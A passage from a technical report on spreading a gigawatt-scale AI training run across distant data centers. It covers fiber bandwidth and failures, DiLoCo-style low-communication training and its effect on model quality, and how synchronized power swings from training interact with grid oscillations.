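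More bandwidth is not enough when steps are too short, because the 24 ms of distance delay alone exceeds 5% of any step under 0.48 seconds. A 0.48-second step corresponds to a batch of about 110 million tokens. With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, the step would last 0.27 seconds and the 5% limit would be under 14 ms. A developer would then have to overlap the exchange with computing, place the sites closer together or exchange gradients less often than every step.

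Links may also deliver less than their rated bandwidth. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary routing can send several large flows from a training job down the same path while other paths stay partly empty. It proposes a different way to assign the network ports that routers use to choose a path. The evidence comes from an emulation of two small data centers, so it does not show how much bandwidth a 10 GW run would lose.

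### When a link or a site fails

If one link in a ring fails, the others still connect all the sites in a line. The exchange would take only slightly longer if the software could rearrange it, because each remaining link would carry the full gradient in each direction instead of 22/23 of it. A second failure would split the sites into two groups.

Meta notes that the failure of a single amplifier site takes down the whole route between two cities. According to Inam and colleagues, ordinary routing protocols can take several seconds to detect a failure and find another path. That is about as long as one training step in Epoch AI's design. The network that Inam and colleagues propose uses a protocol that detects failures within milliseconds.

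In IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber's $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026), a Big Fiber executive says that many customers already want three or four separate routes for more protection. A second route along the whole ring would add about $600 million for fiber and amplifier sites, raising the network's share of the total cost from 1.1% to about 1.3%.

A site failure is more serious. In strictly synchronous training, the other 22 sites would have to wait, which would cost about $3.4 million an hour in rack time. If each site were available 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all 23 would be available together 97.7% of the time. At 99% per site, that would drop to 79%.

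Some failures would probably be correlated. Epoch AI's list includes two plants in New Jersey that stand within about a kilometre of each other, another such pair in Georgia, and six sites in northern Illinois and southern Wisconsin. A grid fault like those in Northern Virginia could affect several of these sites at once.

The run does not have to wait for a missing site if its software can continue without it. The other sites have complete copies of the model and can either train on a smaller batch or take over the missing site's share. If they did so immediately, with each site available 99% of the time, the cluster would lose about 1% of its computing power instead of 21% of its time. When the site returns, it needs an up-to-date copy of the model's weights, which a 6-petabit link can deliver in about 0.2 seconds. Sending the extra data the training method keeps for each weight would add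 a few seconds at most. The difficult part is building software that can remove and restore a whole site without stopping the job.

### Google's Gemini runs

Google has used similar software in production. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers. Google split the model across the chips in each superpod, a tightly connected group of its TPUs, and used data parallelism between superpods. According to the report, Google's network had short enough delays and enough bandwidth for synchronous training.

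*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) reports training a later generation of models with synchronous data parallelism across multiple 8,960-chip pods in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The system dropped the failed group of chips, lost tens of seconds rearranging the job, and continued at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered. Earlier systems would have waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines.

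The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on these rearrangements, and the other half on rare cases in which they failed. But about 4.5% of the computed steps repeated earlier work, mostly because the developers had intervened to correct problems with the model, so roughly 89% of the time went on useful steps.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The later run also used more chips of a newer type, and the earlier one had already used several data centers, so the difference does not measure how much distance lowers goodput.

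Google's reports do not give the distance between the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 used 20 to 200 MW and suspects that the chips were in two to four nearby buildings, possibly on one campus. If so, the run would count as a single site for grid purposes. The Gemini runs are good evidence that synchronous training can continue through frequent failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it can work across hundreds of kilometres or survive the loss of a whole site.

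### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

To test the effect of distance, NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then moved half of the job to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split job ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. Its GPUs performed useful arithmetic at 49% of their theoretical maximum, compared with 51% at the single site.

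A signal took 21 ms to travel from one site to the other and back. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, that corresponds to about 2,100 km of fiber each way, twice the distance between the sites, although network equipment may account for part of the delay. Fiber routes can therefore be much slower than the straight-line distance would imply. The added delay would matter little to a run with steps of several seconds (see the table above), but a longer route would cost more to build.

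The slowdown of about 4% is not directly comparable with the 5% limit in Epoch AI's design, because NVIDIA overlapped much of the exchange with computing and Epoch AI assumed no overlap. NVIDIA also does not give the connection's bandwidth, the batch size or the length of the test, so its result cannot confirm Epoch AI's calculation for 6 petabits per second. Epoch AI's cluster would have about 1,200 times as many GPUs, at 23 sites instead of two. The test suggests that distance is a minor obstacle to synchronous training, and that bandwidth and coordination at gigawatt scale are larger uncertainties.

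## Training methods that let sites run out of step

Synchronous training across distant sites requires very fast links and requires every site to stay in step. Google researchers have developed a family of methods that relax both requirements. Groups of chips train their own copies of the model for many steps and only occasionally combine their progress. The copies diverge in between, so the final model differs from the one synchronous training would have produced and may be worse.

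### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method on which the later ones build. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". DiLoCo divides the chips into M learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Training then repeats four stages:

1. All learners start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each learner trains alone for H ordinary steps and ends with its own weights, θₘ.
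3. The learners average their changes: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).
4. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared weights, θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ), and every learner continues from θ_new.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. They have lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ, the average decrease, is 0.08. An outer optimizer that only subtracted Δ would set the weight to 0.92, the average of the learners' values. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the weights move further in directions that persist from round to round. Nesterov momentum gave better models than simple averaging.

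The chips inside a learner still exchange gradients at every step, so a learner can be an ordinary synchronous job. It could even cover several nearby sites, which means the number of learners need not equal the number of sites.

One round of DiLoCo covers H training steps but moves about as much data between learners as one step of synchronous training, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, each link carries 1.15 petabits about every 4.8 seconds, an average of 240 terabits per second. With H = 500, the value in the main 2023 experiment, each link would carry the same amount every 40 minutes, an average of just under 0.5 terabits per second.

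A link that small would still be too slow, because DiLoCo's learners stop training while they exchange data. They would wait 40 minutes after every 40 minutes of training. Cutting the wait to two minutes, or 5% of the training time, would require about 9.6 terabits per second on each link. This is 12 channels of 800 gigabits per second, compared with 7,500 in the synchronous design.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this effect for a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. The table gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, needed to keep the chips computing for a given share of the time.

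| Exchange | Computing 50% of the time | Computing 95% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 126.5 | 323.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 19.3 | 184.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 2.0 | 33.9 |
| Every 300 steps | 0.7 | 13.3 |

Exchanging updates every 100 steps cuts the bandwidth requirement 63-fold if the chips may sit idle half the time, but less than tenfold if they may sit idle only 5% of the time. The saving probably shrinks because synchronous training can overlap part of the exchange with computing in every step, while DiLoCo can do so only in the last step of each round.

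### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses these waits and the bursts of traffic that cause them. The method splits the model into fragments of a few layers each, and the learners exchange one fragment at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, they would exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still crosses the link once per 100 steps, so total traffic stays the same, but the largest burst is half as big. For a 24-layer model split into three-layer fragments, the largest burst is one-eighth as big.

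The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the result into their weights a few steps later. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, by less than 0.2%. With steps of about five seconds, the exchange could take about 50 seconds without leaving any chips idle, so the tens of milliseconds that distance adds would hardly matter.

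Finally, the learners send each weight's change as a 4-bit number instead of a 16-bit one. Combined with H = 100, this reduces total traffic 400-fold. To train a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, two synchronous groups exchanged 441 terabytes, while two Streaming DiLoCo learners exchanged 1.1 terabytes. The final loss was 2.67 for the synchronous run and 2.66 for the streaming run. Douillard and colleagues estimate that over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, the synchronous run would take 109 hours and the streaming run 53 minutes.

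The method requires each learner to also store the shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, which raises the memory needed for weights and optimizer data by two-thirds. Most of the extra data can stay in the servers' ordinary memory until the learner needs it.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every learner to contribute to every exchange, although learners can apply an update at slightly different times, up to about five training steps apart in the tests. One slow learner delays the rest, and the loss of a whole site can stop the run.

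### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. A central program called the synchronizer holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors. The learners train continuously and communicate with it in the background:

1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
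2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The quorum was one in most of the tests.
3. If time allows, the synchronizer waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their changes, applies the outer optimizer and sends the new version to every learner.

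The grace window runs while the learners are training anyway. In the tests, each exchange could overlap with two training steps. With 5-second steps, an exchange has 10 seconds to finish. If it needs 1 second to reach the quorum and 3 seconds to transfer the fragment, the synchronizer can spend some of the remaining 6 seconds waiting for slower learners.

Each learner's weight in the average is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A second learner has lost half its chips and processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps, so it gets a quarter of the first learner's weight. A third, running at half speed, has processed 12 million tokens in 12 full-size steps, so it gets half the first learner's weight. The third learner gets more weight than the second because the formula assumes that tokens from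 larger batches are more useful.

The team also modified the synchronizer to average the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately for most of the model, then recombine them. The changes point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of M changes is shorter than each one by a factor of roughly the square root of M, or about four with 16 learners. In a test with 16 learners, averaging lengths and directions separately raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

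When a learner fails, its weight in the average drops to zero and the others continue. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a working learner, then applies the fragments that arrived during the transfer. Losing a site would remove that site's computing power without stopping the run, as long as the synchronizer and the remaining links still worked.

One test ran eight learners on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random variation in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the grace window let most learners contribute to each update, which brought the score back to 37.0% while goodput stayed at 100%.

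### Bandwidth and failures in Google's tests

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's public summary of the work, reports that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 gigabits per second with the new method and 198 with synchronous training. Both figures come from a simulation of a five-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, in which the chips compute 95% of the time. The lower figure also assumes that the sites exchange values in 4 bits. At 16 bits, the new method would need 3.3 gigabits per second, so compression accounts for a factor of four in the 236-fold difference.

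The required bandwidth grows with model size and falls as steps get longer. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model and 4.8-second steps, it would be about 2.5 terabits per second. Four 800-gigabit-per-second channels could carry that, if the method worked for a model that large.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as it would have been with all the learners in a single data center. Synchronous training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower or worse. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve far more bandwidth. The team reported the speed of this run but not the quality of the model.

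The resilience tests used simulated failures, at an assumed average of one per chip per year. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The table gives goodput for two kinds of conventional training and for Decoupled DiLoCo.

| Simulated chips | Conventional, cannot drop failed chips | Conventional, can drop them | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
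| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Douillard's chart compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with the 27% and omits the 58%. The 58% is the fairer comparison because Google's Gemini 2.5 run could already drop failed chips and continue. Against that baseline, Decoupled DiLoCo would get about 1.5 times as much useful work from 1.2 million chips.

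The advantage depends heavily on the failure rate, which the team describes as aggressive. The team found that, as a rule of thumb, a system with M learners has about the same goodput as conventional training on 1/M as many chips. For example, eight learners on 1.2 million chips reach 88% goodput, the same as conventional training on 150,000 chips. By the same reasoning, if each chip failed only once every eight years, conventional training on 1.2 million chips should also reach about 88%, and the new method would have much less to gain.

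Because learners can be added and removed during a run, a developer can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In one experiment, a run with four permanent learners gained twelve more for half of its computing work. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training that added the same chips.

### The price in model quality

Exchanging updates less often can make the model worse for two reasons. The learners compute their gradients from different weights, so the average of their changes differs from the change that joint training would have made. If the total batch stays the same, each learner also computes its gradients from only part of it, which makes them noisier.

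Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of nine sizes with H = 30. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary synchronous training for four of those sizes. Lower is better, and the dash marks a combination they did not train.

| Learners | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
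| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | – |

These small percentages matter because reducing loss takes a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to ordinary training in which loss is proportional to the model's size to the power −0.095. They increased the training data in proportion to size, so computing grows with the square of size, and loss is proportional to computing to the power −0.048. Making up for a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more computing.

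A single DiLoCo learner exchanges nothing with other learners, yet it does slightly better than ordinary training because of the extra momentum step. A developer with one site could use the same step, so the effect of splitting should be measured against the row for one learner. At 10 billion parameters, two learners have no higher loss than one, while four have a 0.5% higher loss, which would take about 10% more computing to make up. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight learners have a 1.5% higher loss, which would take about 35% more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same experiments but gives a somewhat higher estimate for going from one learner to eight, at 1.5 times the computing.

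Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale, and the gap between it and ordinary training shrinks steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters. For four learners, however, the gap then stops shrinking. Their fitted curves imply that four learners would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and beat it by 0.3% or 0.4% at 10 billion, but the model they trained at 10 billion was 0.3% worse. They had not tuned the settings separately for that model, which may explain the shortfall. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the penalty will disappear at the frontier, especially for eight or more learners.

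Whether the original paper shows a penalty depends on the comparison. With eight learners and H = 500, its 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02, while synchronous training with the same computing and data reached 15.30. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.) But the synchronous run used a batch eight times the normal size. A run that spent the same computing on eight times as many steps at the normal batch size reached 14.72, although it took eight times as long. Going from 8 to 64 learners lowered perplexity only to 14.96, despite using eight times as much data and computing.

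DiLoCo works better with large batches than ordinary training does. In the fitted laws, the best total batch for eight learners is about twice that for one. On the same chips, each step would last about twice as long, so the learners would have more time to exchange data.

Longer intervals between exchanges also worsen model performance. In the 2023 experiments, raising the interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps increased perplexity by 2.9%, which corresponds to a loss about 1% higher. Charles and colleagues found a smaller effect in larger models, for H up to 300. Decoupled DiLoCo's main tests used H = 24, so they show little about intervals of hundreds of steps.

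The number of learners is a bigger concern. *LACCO* (2026) tested DiLoCo on a model with 134 million parameters, keeping H at 30 and the total batch fixed. Loss was 3% higher with eight learners than with two, and nearly 7% higher with sixteen than with two. The other settings also stayed the same, so retuning them might reduce the difference.

The same experiments suggest that training during the exchange is harder with many learners. In one variant, where each learner relies on its own changes until the average arrives, loss was 0.2% above DiLoCo's with two learners and 9.6% above with sixteen. The method that *LACCO* proposes stayed within 1% of DiLoCo throughout. Streaming DiLoCo's overlap did almost no harm in tests with two learners, but it might do more with sixteen.

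The evidence on the quality of models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly benchmark scores. The table compares average scores for training with eight learners and for synchronous training, without simulated failures.

| Model and training data | Text, synchronous | Text, 8 learners | Images, synchronous | Images, 8 learners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
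| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 69.8% | 58.7% | 58.8% |

The text scores are close in all three cases, and the gap in image scores disappears with longer training. When the team repeated the longest run with the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips, the scores barely changed. A smaller model did slightly worse on image tasks with sixteen learners than with eight. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce that difference.

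Benchmarks give only a rough comparison between Decoupled DiLoCo and synchronous training. After identical fine-tuning, the five-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 35.4% on a set of mathematics problems, against 23.8% for the synchronous model. On a knowledge test, it scored 18.6% against 21.4%. Differences this large in both directions could easily hide a 1% difference in loss, which would still be equivalent to a fifth of the training compute. A fitted loss curve for Decoupled DiLoCo, like the one for the original method, would be more informative.

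The compression looks safer, since sending changes as 4-bit numbers raised the loss by only 0.09% in a run with simulated failures. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, so there is little left to gain from using fewer bits. In *DeToNATION* (2026), From, Nielsen and colleagues instead send only the fast-moving components of the gradients. They report much faster training with a loss similar to that of full exchange, but groups of chips must still keep in step.

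These penalties should be compared with the cost of a fast network. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, synchronous exchange adds only about 1% to the cost and less than 5% to the training time. A penalty equivalent to 10% more computing with four learners, or 35% with eight, would cost much more than the network. A developer who can obtain enough fiber therefore has little reason to adopt DiLoCo for its lower traffic alone. The case for DiLoCo is stronger where fiber would take too long to build, where chips of different speeds must work together, or where failures are so common that synchronous training wastes a third of the cluster.

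### How far the tests are from the frontier

All these quality results come from small runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training Google's five-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² operations. The 10-billion-parameter models in Charles and colleagues' study each took fewer, because they were trained on only 200 billion tokens each. Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as many operations as Google's model, and Epoch AI's 10 GW run would take more than a million times as many.

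Companies that pool computers over the internet have gone somewhat further. One of them, Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit exchange to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. Its learners trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges of 7 minutes, so they spent roughly 16% of the time waiting. Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as a conventional model from the same period trained with similar computing power. This suggests that the loss of quality was modest, although comparing models from two developers can't isolate that loss.

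The largest runs of this kind that Epoch AI had found by December 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible and expects a shortage of chips, rather than bandwidth, to limit these projects. That limit would not apply to Google or another company with several gigawatt sites of its own, so the gap is not evidence that the method fails at scale.

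No one has yet tested the combination a 10 GW run would need: trillions of parameters, sites with over 100,000 chips each and possibly more than 16 learners. A developer could keep the number of learners within the tested range by grouping sites, though the model would still be larger than those tested. If the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design formed four learners, each learner would be a synchronous job over fiber, and only the links between the four groups would carry DiLoCo's lighter traffic.

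### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Some training work can run at separate sites without a new method. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a mathematics problem. An automatic check scores each rollout, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Each site can produce rollouts with its own copy of the model, without exchanging anything with the other sites while it does so.

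The sites send their rollouts to the chips that update the model, and from time to time they receive new weights. A billion tokens of rollouts would take about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per token, and the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model would take 64 gigabytes. A link of 5 gigabits per second could send the rollouts in about 6 seconds and the weights in under two minutes.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the delay in sending new weights does little harm because sites can keep generating rollouts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. If one site disconnects, the others carry on, and the run gets fewer rollouts per hour.

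Generating rollouts also takes a large part of the computing. A chip producing text one token at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle while it fetches data from memory, so generation takes more chip time than the number of operations suggests. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model and used four times as much computing as the nodes that trained it. The ratio was high partly because the program discarded groups of attempts that all scored alike, which give the model nothing to learn from.

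At that ratio, a 5 GW reinforcement-learning operation could spread 4 GW of rollout generation over any number of sites and use only 1 GW for the training job. But INTELLECT-2 is a single example with a fairly small model, and the ratio depends on how long the rollouts are and how many the developer discards. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so dividing the work is not always worthwhile even when it is possible.

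Synthetic data generation is even easier to divide among sites. An existing model writes text for training another model, and its weights do not change while it does so. Once a site has a copy of the model, it only has to send back the finished text. Sites need to cooperate more closely only if the model is too large for any one of them. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project faced this problem because it used small computers, and it split the model's layers among them, but a large data center would have room for the whole model.

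How much this helps depends on how much of the training compute goes to such work, and Epoch AI gives no figure for frontier models. If reinforcement learning took half of a developer's training compute and rollouts took four-fifths of that, 40% of the total could move to other sites. If reinforcement learning took only a fifth, with the same rollout share, 16% could move. Any synthetic data generation would add to these percentages.

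Even a large share would not necessarily shrink the biggest synchronous job, because the stages run one after another. A developer normally pre-trains a model before applying reinforcement learning, and may want to use all its chips for pre-training until it finishes. The developer could instead pre-train the next model at the largest site while smaller sites generate rollouts for the current one. This would keep every site busy without DiLoCo, but the pre-training run would still be limited by what its site could support.

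## What splitting a run does to the swings on the grid

Bashir and colleagues argue that if developers spread the same chips over hundreds of sites, the swings in power demand from their independent workloads would partly cancel, restoring load diversity. This holds only if the workloads are independent, but the sites of one synchronous run compute and pause together, however far apart they are.

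### One rhythm at every site

In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the fiber adds a delay of 24 ms to steps of about 5 seconds. That is about 0.5% of a cycle, so the sites' swings add up to almost their full sum. At 20 Hz the same delay is almost half a cycle, so the fastest components of the swings would no longer line up. But those components mainly affect generators close to each site, where the other sites' swings would have little effect anyway.

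Splitting a run can make the combined swing worse if the exchange between sites doesn't overlap with computing, because the exchange then adds about 0.22 seconds to every pause. A 0.65-second pause in a 4.75-second step would become a 0.87-second pause in a step of about 5 seconds. The part of the swing at the step frequency would grow by about 25%, according to the formula for a rectangular swing.

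If demand falls by 40% in each pause, the whole run swings by 4 GW and an average site by 174 MW. All 23 sites would be on the Eastern grid, so the full 4 GW swing would fall on that grid. This is slightly more than the demand PJM lost in July 2026. The swing would recur at every step, but each pause would end before frequency had moved as far as it did in July 2026.

### What shrinks with the site

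The effects on local voltage and on the shafts of nearby generators shrink roughly in proportion to site size if the sites are far enough apart. The table compares one campus with 23 equal sites and, for illustration only, applies the 10 MW limit proposed in Texas to each connection.

| | One 10 GW campus | 23 sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Swing at each connection | 4,000 MW | 174 MW |
| Share of the swing to remove | 99.75% | 94% |
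| Total swing without smoothing | 4,000 MW | 4,000 MW |
| Largest total swing if every site meets the limit | 10 MW | 230 MW |

Splitting a run makes its power swings easier to smooth, but every site still needs smoothing. To meet the limit by splitting alone, the developer would need 400 sites of 25 MW each.

The last row shows a weakness in limits that apply to each site separately. If the swings that remain after smoothing are still synchronized across sites, 23 compliant sites can together disturb the wider grid 23 times as much as one compliant campus. A per-site limit protects nearby generators, but it caps the total swing only if few sites run the same job.

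Splitting a run also reduces load loss by less than the size of the sites suggests. If a fault disconnects one 435 MW site and the run cannot continue without it, the other 22 sites stall, as the blocks of a divided campus would. Their demand falls by 40%, so the grid loses about 4.3 GW, including the failed site. That is less than the 10 GW that a single campus could drop, but about ten times the demand of the site that failed.

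### How much swing an inter-area oscillation can take

Distance gives little protection against slow oscillations. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* notes that the 2019 oscillation that began in Florida reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. The paper derives a limit on cluster size from a model with two groups of generators joined by a transmission line. If the training steps repeat exactly at the natural frequency of the oscillation between the groups, the largest permissible amplitude of the cluster's swing is

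A = 8π × E × Δf × ζ × fₖ / (B² × fₛ).

Here Δf is the permitted frequency deviation near the cluster, ζ the damping ratio, fₖ the natural frequency and fₛ the normal grid frequency. E₁ and E₂ are the energies stored in the rotating machines of the two groups, with the cluster in group 1. From these, E = E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂) and B = E₂/(E₁ + E₂). A grid with less damping or less stored energy can withstand only smaller power swings from the cluster.

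The paper applies the formula to the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid with ten generators and 6.1 GW of demand. In one 0.6 Hz oscillation, the New England generators swing against a large generator that represents New York. The permitted deviation is 0.05 Hz.

| Damping ratio | Largest cluster of H100 chips | Deviation with 100,000 chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 66,900 | 0.075 Hz |
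| 5% | 111,500 | 0.045 Hz |
| 10% | 222,900 | 0.022 Hz |

With 3% damping, a swing with an amplitude of only 25 MW from 100,000 chips would make the power on the line to New York oscillate by 266 MW. Frequency would cross the limit about ten seconds after the job started. The developer could cut the deviation to 0.010 Hz by changing the batch size so that each step takes 2.5 seconds instead of 1.67, though this might slow training. Step times are dangerous only in two narrow ranges, 1.61–1.72 seconds and 3.27–3.40 seconds. In the second range, the component of the chips' power draw at twice the step frequency drives the oscillation.

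These figures come from an idealised calculation that covers one oscillation under fixed grid conditions. It assumes a perfect square wave, which makes the limit conservative. The paper checks the result by solving the same two-group equations numerically, but has not yet tested the criterion in a detailed grid simulation or against data from a real facility.

The test system is also much smaller than the Eastern grid, where the paper reports measured oscillations of 0.16–0.32 Hz. Those frequencies match steps of 3.1 to 6.3 seconds, and Epoch AI's 4.8-second step is in the middle of that range. The paper estimates that such low frequencies would make the limits about three times tighter. But that estimate assumes the test system's stored energy of 78 gigawatt-seconds, and the real grid has many times more.

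A rough calculation shows how the two differences combine. Suppose 300 GVA of generators are running on the Eastern grid, half at each end of a 0.2 Hz oscillation, and they store 4 seconds' worth of their rated power, or 1,200 gigawatt-seconds. The formula then gives an amplitude limit of about 150 MW with 3% damping and 500 MW with 10%. An unsmoothed 10 GW run with all its sites at one end would have an amplitude of over 1 GW at the step frequency, well above either limit. If each of the 23 sites smoothed its swing to 10 MW, the total amplitude would be at most 115 MW, which is below the limit even with 3% damping. In this example, smoothing brings the run within the limit and splitting it across sites doesn't help.

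A step length that is safe today may become unsafe as the grid changes, so a developer who relies on it would have to recheck it. Mughees and colleagues report that as power electronics replace rotating generators, oscillations that used to be near 0.5–0.8 Hz are moving towards 0.1–0.3 Hz, generally with less damping.

### Sites at opposite ends

When demand falls at one end of an inter-area oscillation, the generators there speed up relative to those at the other end. When it falls at both ends at once, both groups speed up together, so the effects on the oscillation partly cancel. Swings in demand at two sites therefore reinforce each other if the sites are at the same end and in step, or at opposite ends and half a cycle apart.

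Suppose a developer moves half of a run from New England to New York in the 39-bus model. The table, calculated from the two-group equations, compares the split run's push on the 0.6 Hz oscillation with the push from the whole run in New England.

| Timing of the two halves | Push on the oscillation |
|---|---:|
| In step | 22% |
| Random | 57% (typical) |
| Half a cycle apart | 78% |

If 36% of the run were in New England and 64% in New York, and the two sites stayed in step, their power swings would not drive this oscillation. Training methods that let the sites drift out of step would make the oscillation worse. The frequency of the whole grid would still respond to the sum of the two swings.

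A large grid has several oscillations with different patterns, so two sites whose effects cancel in one oscillation may reinforce another. The sites' demand can also change the damping. In simulations in *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025), more data-center load at one set of locations weakened the damping of oscillations at 0.40 and 0.63 Hz. At another set, it raised the damping ratio of a 0.64 Hz oscillation from 1.5% to nearly 16%. In one case, the damping of one oscillation improved but a different oscillation became unstable. A developer therefore needs a study of the actual grid to know whether splitting a run between two sites will reduce or worsen the oscillations. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a way to find the locations where a given fluctuation would cause the largest oscillation.

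Power swings do not add up across sites on separate synchronous grids. The three main US grids exchange power only through direct-current links, whose controls set the flow independently of the frequency on either side. A 10 GW run split evenly between the Eastern and Western grids would swing each by 2 GW. The longer distance between sites would hardly slow training. Texas could take only a much smaller share, because frequency there is far more sensitive to changes in demand.

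### Simulations of clustered and dispersed sites

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, compared clustered and dispersed placements of seven 1 GW data centers in a model of the Western grid with 60.8 GW of demand. Each site ran its own training job rather than part of one synchronous run. The main jobs repeated at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Only a fifth of each site's demand was AI computing, and the main job's power fell by about 30% in a pause. This implies a swing of roughly 54 MW per site, far below the 380–480 MW estimated earlier for a gigawatt site running one job.

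Grid frequency still oscillated by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. Concentrating the same total demand in three larger sites made the oscillations stronger. If the sites' swings were randomly timed, the expected increase would be about 50%, because three swings would cancel each other less than seven would.

Ko and Zhu found that dispersed sites caused larger oscillations than clustered ones, the opposite of what they expected. Dispersed sites strengthened the main oscillation near 1.2 Hz and added others near 0.5 and 0.8 Hz. But the comparison is flawed because Ko and Zhu placed the clustered sites in a zone that avoided the points most involved in the grid's unstable oscillations, while some dispersed sites were close to such points. The result is good evidence that location matters, but it doesn't show that dispersal is harmful in itself. Clustering also had a drawback, since one simulation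 with clustered sites stopped when voltage at one point fell to 83.7% of normal.

The size of the oscillations probably doesn't carry over to a real grid, because the model already had unstable oscillations before any training job disturbed it, and operators would not knowingly run a grid in that condition. In a second model, of part of the Eastern grid, the unstable oscillations were mostly below 0.25 Hz, away from the frequency of the jobs' power swings. Grid frequency moved by at most about 0.1 Hz, half as much as in the Western model. Reducing the swings at the data centers worked considerably better than adding damping at the generators.

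### Sites that run out of step

With methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners' pauses don't have to coincide. If N sites each hold one learner, and their swings are equal in size and randomly timed, the total swing is typically √N times a single site's swing. For 23 sites, that is 4.8 times a single site's swing, or 21% of the total if all the sites paused at once. A 10 GW run split this way would typically swing by about 0.83 GW instead of 4 GW.

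The reduction is smaller if the timing is partly aligned. Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems*, give the general formula for N sites with equal fluctuations:
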